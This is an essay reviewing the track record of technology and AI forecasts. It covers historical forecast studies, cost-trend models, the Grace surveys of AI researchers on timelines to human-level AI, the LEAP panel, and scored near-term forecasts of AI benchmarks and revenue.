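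Mullins's statistical test doesn't show that experts beat random guessing, though Mullins concluded that every method did. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The test started from the assumption that experts did at least as well as a guess, and looked for strong evidence that they did worse. After Mullins removed outliers, 10 of the experts' 58 forecasts (17%) succeeded, which is too close to 21% to reject the assumption but hardly supports it.

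Both studies report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. However, Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. The events in 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had happened, on average about six years sooner than predicted. An overdue event that still hasn't happened is late by an unknown number of years, so it is left out of the average. This omission matters for AGI, where every predicted date that has passed so far was too early.

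Kott and Perconti's 76% should also be discounted somewhat. They left out statements too vague to judge, and changed "X may be possible if research goes well" to "X will be available". The technologists judged the statements about two years before 2020. A technology that was already close to working in the 1990s counted as much as a distant one. Even so, the results by subject resemble Albright's. Statements about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare scored 87% on average, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

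### Forecasts that nobody can score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to judge.

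Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the forecast did not define a city, and the sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that year. The team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts it had judged clear enough to assess.

Forecasters also seldom stated their confidence, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no simple rule or poll from the time to show which forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser found the random-guess comparisons in the studies by Fye and Mullins unconvincing. The forecasters had little reason to be careful, because the people who paid for the forecasts rarely planned to check them.

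Researchers can score only some forecasts, and these lean towards quantities that somebody was already measuring, such as populations and fuel efficiency, which are often easier to predict than inventions. Even among these forecasts, hit rates vary widely. In 1976 George Wise sorted old predictions into 18 technological areas and found, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, that the share correct ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%.

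The forecasts that people remember are an even less representative sample. Muehlhauser notes that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient predictions, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. The press has celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014. In AI, people more often recall the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Neither example is much evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

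A hit rate also leaves out everything that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey found a similar problem when they reviewed American energy forecasts. According to Berkeley Lab, where two of them worked, many major forecasts overestimated how much energy the country would use in 2000 because forecasters gave too little weight to surprises outside their models.

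### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of AI predictions is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They used a collection of 257 published predictions going back to 1950, and could reduce 95 of them to a single date for human-level AI. Human-level AI had not arrived, so they couldn't calculate a hit rate and instead compared how many years ahead each person had placed it.

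Armstrong and Sotala reported that more than a third of the predictions they examined put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Many people took these findings as evidence that AI experts have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive.

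Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. The column they had used for this seems to have recorded how each person reached the prediction, with reliance on expert authority as one option. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, AGI researchers expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did.

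That difference doesn't show who is right. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The original result would have been weak evidence even without the error, because non-experts often repeat what experts say, so the two groups would give similar dates even if the experts knew nothing.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem, which is that a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave AI less than 22 years. The failed predictions therefore had to be fairly old or have fairly short timelines, whatever the forecasters' skill. The collection also consists of statements that people chose to publish, and someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who has no idea when it will arrive. The forecasters also used different notions of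 human-level AI, and reducing each prediction to one date removed any uncertainty they had expressed.

### Extending a trend

Forecasts of a technology's cost are much easier to score, because cost is a number that people keep recording. The simplest method assumes that costs will keep changing at their past average rate. This generalizes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors of such forecasts should be and tested their calculation on 53 technologies.

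They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock in year *t*. With an ordinary trend line, each shock is temporary and the cost should return to the line. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year is also 20% higher.

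To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a new shock, and if the shocks are independent with variance *K*², together they contribute *K*²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of the trend is also slightly off, and that mistake grows with every year it is extended, contributing *K*²τ²/*m*. The typical size of the error is the square root of the total:

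*K*√(τ + τ²/*m*)

At first the error grows roughly with the square root of time. The error grows almost in proportion to time once the forecast reaches much further ahead than the record goes back. The table shows the factor by which the real cost would typically be above or below the forecast if *K* is 0.1, which means shocks of about 10% a year.

| Years ahead | Trend known exactly | Trend estimated from 20 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes |
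|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 2.72 |

If a forecast based on only five yearly changes says that something will cost $100 in twenty years, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will cost between $37 and $272, and even that range assumes that *K* is known.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. They picked a past date, made a forecast using only earlier data, and compared it with what happened. Many of their records had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test the model well on any one technology, so they divided each error by its expected size and pooled the results. The errors for different technologies and forecast horizons then followed roughly the same distribution. To get a good fit, they had to assume that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which makes errors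 larger than the basic formula gives.

This let them attach a probability to a forecast and point to a record that supports it. For example, they estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The estimate accounts for sudden changes of trend, because the historical errors included several. But it depends on the assumption that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, differing only in their average trend and the size of their shocks.

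### Experts against trends

Experts have mostly failed to forecast energy costs better than a simple trend would, even though they know things about a technology that its past prices do not contain. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. For solar panels and batteries, many cost projections are still too high, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

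In an unusually large survey, *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked 163 specialists how the cost of wind power would change. In their median scenario, the specialists expected costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030. When Wiser's team surveyed specialists again in 2020, costs had already fallen much faster than the first group predicted, and the new group's cost forecast for 2050 was about half the first group's. The experts had revised their forecasts sensibly, but a planner who relied on the first survey would have been badly misled within five years.

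In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with statistical forecasts generated from the data available at the time. They checked both against actual costs in 2019. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case, so the statistical forecasts did better partly because their ranges were wider.

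Meng and colleagues used two kinds of model. One extended the trend in costs over time, as Farmer and Lafond did. The other used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two models' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. When one was too optimistic, the other usually was too, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between models with independent errors would be.

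Trends are also less useful for forecasting new technologies, because their records are short. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, can differ materially even when they assume the same rate of learning. The forecasts also depend on whether production experience in one country carries over to factories in another, and whether different designs share improvements. The right model is disputed, as it is for AGI.

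Experts may be more useful in forecasting if they judge a technology's features, which they can do reliably, and analysts estimate the rate of cost decline from past cases. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customized for each site. Analysts then look up how fast costs fell for other technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues (2024) tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

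AGI forecasters would have trouble copying this method, because cost curves are much easier to predict than the arrival of a new kind of machine. A technology has a cost curve only if somebody managed to build and sell it, so inventions that never worked are missing from the data. Everyone also agrees on what a dollar per watt means, and the forecaster is estimating how far a familiar quantity will move, not whether something unprecedented will appear.

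Some inputs to an AI forecast do resemble a cost curve. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are useful for prediction because they follow from the economics of hardware. But to predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing power it requires. If the power available doubles every year and two forecasters disagree about the requirement by a factor of 1,000, their dates will be about ten years apart, even when both have predicted the trend perfectly.

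## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Trends in computing power don't show how much AGI requires, so people who want a date often ask AI researchers. They know the technology well, but probably few have ever worked out a probability for each year in which machines might overtake people at everything. A survey may record a belief they already hold, or it may prompt them to make up an answer on the spot. Asking the same question in different words is one way to tell which has happened, because improvised answers are more likely than settled beliefs to change with the wording.

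### The surveys led by Katja Grace

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth survey dates from December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey and was released as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then published in a journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

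For the 2023 survey, the team found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published the year before at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work, and 15% of the remaining people responded. The team offered each of them $50 to take part, after a pilot showed that payment increased responses.

Of the researchers invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), 15% responded. One reader objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The team had tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitations. The response rate was not low for such a large mailing, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the views of the other 85% are still unknown.

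The survey had two descriptions of human-level AI:

- *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- *Full automation of labour* exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both descriptions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

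### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation.

The team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points. This gives a probability *Fᵢ*(*t*) that person *i* would assign to arrival by year *t*. The pooled forecast is the average of these probabilities over all *n* people:

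*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)] / *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters cannot pass through every set of three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, curves that matched every point exactly produced almost the same pooled forecast.

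The method of pooling matters more. Averaging the years people named would be useless, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000 years, and the median was 50 years. Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year, which gives a more confident forecast than the mean, but had very little confidence that this was an improvement.

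### A gap of 69 years

The pooled forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The later date for full automation is odd, because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so full automation should arrive at about the same time or earlier.

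Someone who held both pooled forecasts would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the chance of full automation reaches only 20% by 2051. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its milestone is reached on time. A bookmaker could sell this person a ticket on high-level machine intelligence by 2047 for 50 cents and buy from them a ticket on full automation by 2051 for 20 cents. If the first milestone guarantees the second within four years, the person loses at least 30 cents whatever happens.

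The two dates come from different samples, so no single respondent has to be this inconsistent. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the samples should have had similar views. The gap therefore suggests that a typical researcher's date depends heavily on which description they see. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to build machines that do everything better and then barely use them for generations. He thought it more likely that they had not considered the matter very hard.

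Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, respondents would have to be very pessimistic. If high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 without a disruption, the overall chance of full automation by 2051 could be as low as 20% only if a disruption were at least 60% likely.

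The order of the questions could also matter. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of difficulties they would not think of when asked about "every task", so the later date might reflect more thought. But the order could equally have biased people by making them dwell on the hardest case.

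Some respondents may also have read "full automation" as meaning that machines had actually replaced workers, although the question explicitly excludes economic deployment. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in a report for RAND, which describes the full automation estimate as requiring deployment. If respondents did the same, they may have had coherent views about two different events, but the published date of 2116 would not answer the question that Grace's team asked.

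Readers seldom see the discrepancy. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, and one gave both.

### Naming years and naming probabilities

The answer format also makes a large difference, even for the same milestone. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show this for high-level machine intelligence.

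| Question in the 2023 survey | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

People who named years typically put a 50% chance 20 years away. People who named probabilities typically gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and a 50% chance at 40. After fitting and pooling, the median wait was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. The published forecast of 2047, 24 years after 2023, is a compromise between the two groups, whose separate forecasts would have been about 2040 and 2057.

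The strangeness of human-level AI can't be the whole explanation, because people who named probabilities and people who named years also gave different answers about a familiar job. Those who named probabilities typically gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace shop assistants by 2043. Among those who named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

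The format may influence people by suggesting an answer. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% invites them to assume the milestone will arrive, whereas someone given a list of years can easily write 0% beside each one. Respondents may also have a range of probabilities in mind, with the wording determining which part they report. A researcher who thinks the chance within 20 years is between 30% and 50% could honestly give either answer in the table. In that case the survey measures a belief that is too vague to express as a single date.

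Format can have a much larger effect on estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When people answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of other unlikely events, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues note that the respondents were college graduates, and that AI researchers' quantitative training might make them somewhat less susceptible to this effect.

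AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys by pointing out that in 2023 four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction all had medians of 5% or 10%. This shows that researchers do not respond at random to every change of wording. But all four questions asked for percentages, so their agreement does not show that researchers would give similar answers in another format.

### Signs of improvisation

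Some answers in the 2023 survey could not have expressed a belief. About 7% of respondents (196 people) gave a milestone a lower chance of arriving by a later date than by an earlier one. Seven of them gave chances that added up to 100%, as if the three dates were competing options. The team treated the falling probabilities as errors and removed them.

Asking the same people again is a more direct test of stability, and LEAP has done this with a different question. Its panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with those they gave about nine months later, and found that 74% had moved by no more than one point. This is some evidence that their opinions last, but the test is fairly generous, since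 someone at 8 could move to the level of credit cards or agriculture and still count as stable.

Some medians in Grace's surveys have also been steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the typical respondent gave about an even chance that AI research done by AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. This may be because researchers' opinions stayed the same over those seven years, or because many people say "about even" when they have no idea.

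### How the dates moved

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in the same fourteen months. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the two conferences surveyed previously held much the same views as the other respondents, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the change.

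The 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is easier to interpret than the dates themselves. The two answer formats differ by more than that, 17 years, but both surveys used both formats, so any bias from the formats should largely cancel out when the surveys are compared. Even the 2023 respondents who named probabilities, the group with the later dates, expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 in the pooled 2022 forecast.

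Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. These dates had less room to move earlier, because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years. Still, the large revision seems to have come more from a changed impression of AI as a whole than from faster progress on the listed tasks.

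AI Impacts released the results of the December 2024 survey only in September 2026, so earlier publications, such as Sarma and colleagues' RAND report, call the 2023 survey the most recent. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

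The team warned that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so respondents had not seen the progress of 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this progress included mathematical results that the respondents' median answer had forecast for around 2054.

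### A panel that answered in 2026

The LEAP panel forecast AGI more recently, in April and May 2026. Its experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI comes, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

| | Grace's survey, December 2024 | LEAP, April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | A system on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour |
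| What settles it | Feasibility | More than half of the panel agree that it exists |
| Assumption behind the date | Science continues without major disruption | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Median year | 2042 | 2050 |

LEAP's milestone looks considerably easier because it excludes physical work and allows machines to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than people. LEAP's experts also answered sixteen months later, after a period of fast progress. Yet the date they gave was eight years later, or about fifteen years later if one includes their 20% chance that AGI won't come this century.

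Part of the difference may come from the rules, since a system could be feasible for some time before a company sold it, and longer still before half of a panel agreed that it qualified. LEAP's experts also include people from industry and policy, and the institute pools their answers differently. Finding out how much each of these matters would require asking the same people both questions.

The answers differ even more under a looser definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll is too small to reveal much about the field, but it shows that a date by which researchers expect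 AGI means little without the full question they were asked.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled forecast can be spread over many decades because each respondent is unsure or because the respondents disagree. Suppose the five members of one panel each give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each decade from the 2030s to the 2070s. On a second panel, each member is certain of a different one of those decades. Everyone treats the years within a decade as equally likely.

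| Method of pooling | Everyone is unsure | Everyone is sure, but they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, as Grace's team does | Median 2055, quartiles 2042 and 2067 | Median 2055, quartiles 2042 and 2067 |
| Take the median of each person's median and quartiles, as LEAP does | Median 2055, quartiles 2042 and 2067 | Median 2055, quartiles 2052 and 2057 |

The median is 2055 in every case, so publishing only that year hides both kinds of spread. Averaging the probabilities keeps the overall spread but doesn't show where it comes from. LEAP's method shows how unsure a typical member is, but it makes the second panel look confident about the 2050s when four of its five members are certain that AGI will come in another decade.

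Real respondents are both unsure and divided. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all of LEAP's questions at the time, about half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and about half from disagreement between experts. If the same were true of AGI, the spread of the experts' combined forecasts would be about √2 times the typical expert's, and the 26 years between LEAP's published quartiles would become roughly 37.

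Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey disagreed widely about when full automation would arrive. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. Some of this spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded, so Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

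Respondents didn't seem to know how much their forecasts differed. When the team asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

The published graphs could add to the confusion because they show a narrow band around the pooled curve. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average opinion, so it shrinks as more people take part, even if they disagree as much as ever. A change in the mix of respondents could also move the pooled date without anyone changing their mind, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did.

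The pooled forecast for full automation of labour reflects the views of hardly any respondents. It passes 50% early in the next century, but Adamczewski's plot of the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 shows one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If the respondents in those clusters mean what they wrote, many of them are badly wrong, and comparing their reasons might show which ones. If they all privately thought the chance was about 50%, the pooled curve could look the same, but comparing their reasons would reveal much less.

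## How forecasts of AI capabilities have scored

Comparing reasons is slow and has seldom changed minds in past debates. Another way to judge whose beliefs about AI deserve attention is to score the forecasts that have already come due. Nobody can do this for AGI, but people have also forecast test results, company revenues and mathematical proofs, often only one to three years ahead.

The forecasting site Metaculus made an early attempt to score AI forecasts, using 152 AI questions it had settled. According to Open Philanthropy, the site's users did significantly better than chance on these questions, but worse than on the site's questions as a whole. Later reviews show more clearly where forecasters went wrong.

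### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, in which experts and superforecasters failed to persuade one another about long-run dangers, also included short-run questions. It had 172 questions and 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts on them.

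Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table lists probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* with the Brier score each would get as a yes-or-no forecast.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
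|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

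On these outcomes, both groups scored much worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 0.84 look almost equally bad, but the ratio of their probabilities separates the groups better. The experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, which was 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure. The result favours the experts' forecast by that factor, slightly less than the factor of four by which two heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about AI, but it doesn't make 8.6% a good forecast.

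On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

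Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change can't have worked well for the AI tests, where scores rose a great deal.

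Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. Medians help because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. They can't remove an error that most of the group shares, which is probably why taking the median didn't prevent underestimates of AI progress.

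### Forecasts for 2025

A group that expected fast progress did better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results with AI Digest and another forecasting group.

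While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised some of the starting scores, so the table gives the scores with and without o3 where they differ a lot.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
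| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These medians were far more accurate than a forecast of no change would have been. Two were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but the miss doubled to nearly 13 percentage points after a later correction. The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents had wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions invites scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would disclose.

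The improvement over the XPT has at least two possible causes. These forecasters looked one year ahead instead of nearly three, and they came from an audience that already believed AI was moving fast. Such a group will look skilled in any year when progress is fast, and the survey can't separate this effect from that of the shorter horizon.

Respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the tests. They gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on AI's power to persuade people, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

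The median respondent also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even the tripling that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have raised that to only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

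### Forecasts for 2026

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the LEAP panel the year before, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. The table shows some of his comparisons. The time horizon in the third row is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

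| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
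| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LEAP's experts underestimated progress even more on LiveCodeBench Pro. In a survey that ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test shortly after the survey closed, five years early. That version had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and luck could have moved the score by ten points or more. Todd's higher figure suggests luck isn't the main explanation.

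The timing of his review exaggerates the pattern, though. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and Todd wrote two months before then. The best score on a test can pass a forecast early but can fall short only at the deadline, so an early review catches forecasts that were too slow and misses those that were too fast. Todd's own forecast of company revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high. The timing can't explain FrontierMath, where the score was almost three times his forecast months before the deadline, or the forecasts that were due at the end of 2025.

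Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts that progress would be slower than it was. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. When a low score is rising at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees 2% become 4% and adds two points each year expects 10% after three more years, while one who keeps doubling expects 32%. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

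He also found that not everyone underestimated AI. Heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by this point.

### A forecast about the rules of a prize

A forecast can look badly wrong and still score well if its resolution criteria differ from what readers have in mind. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving one by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

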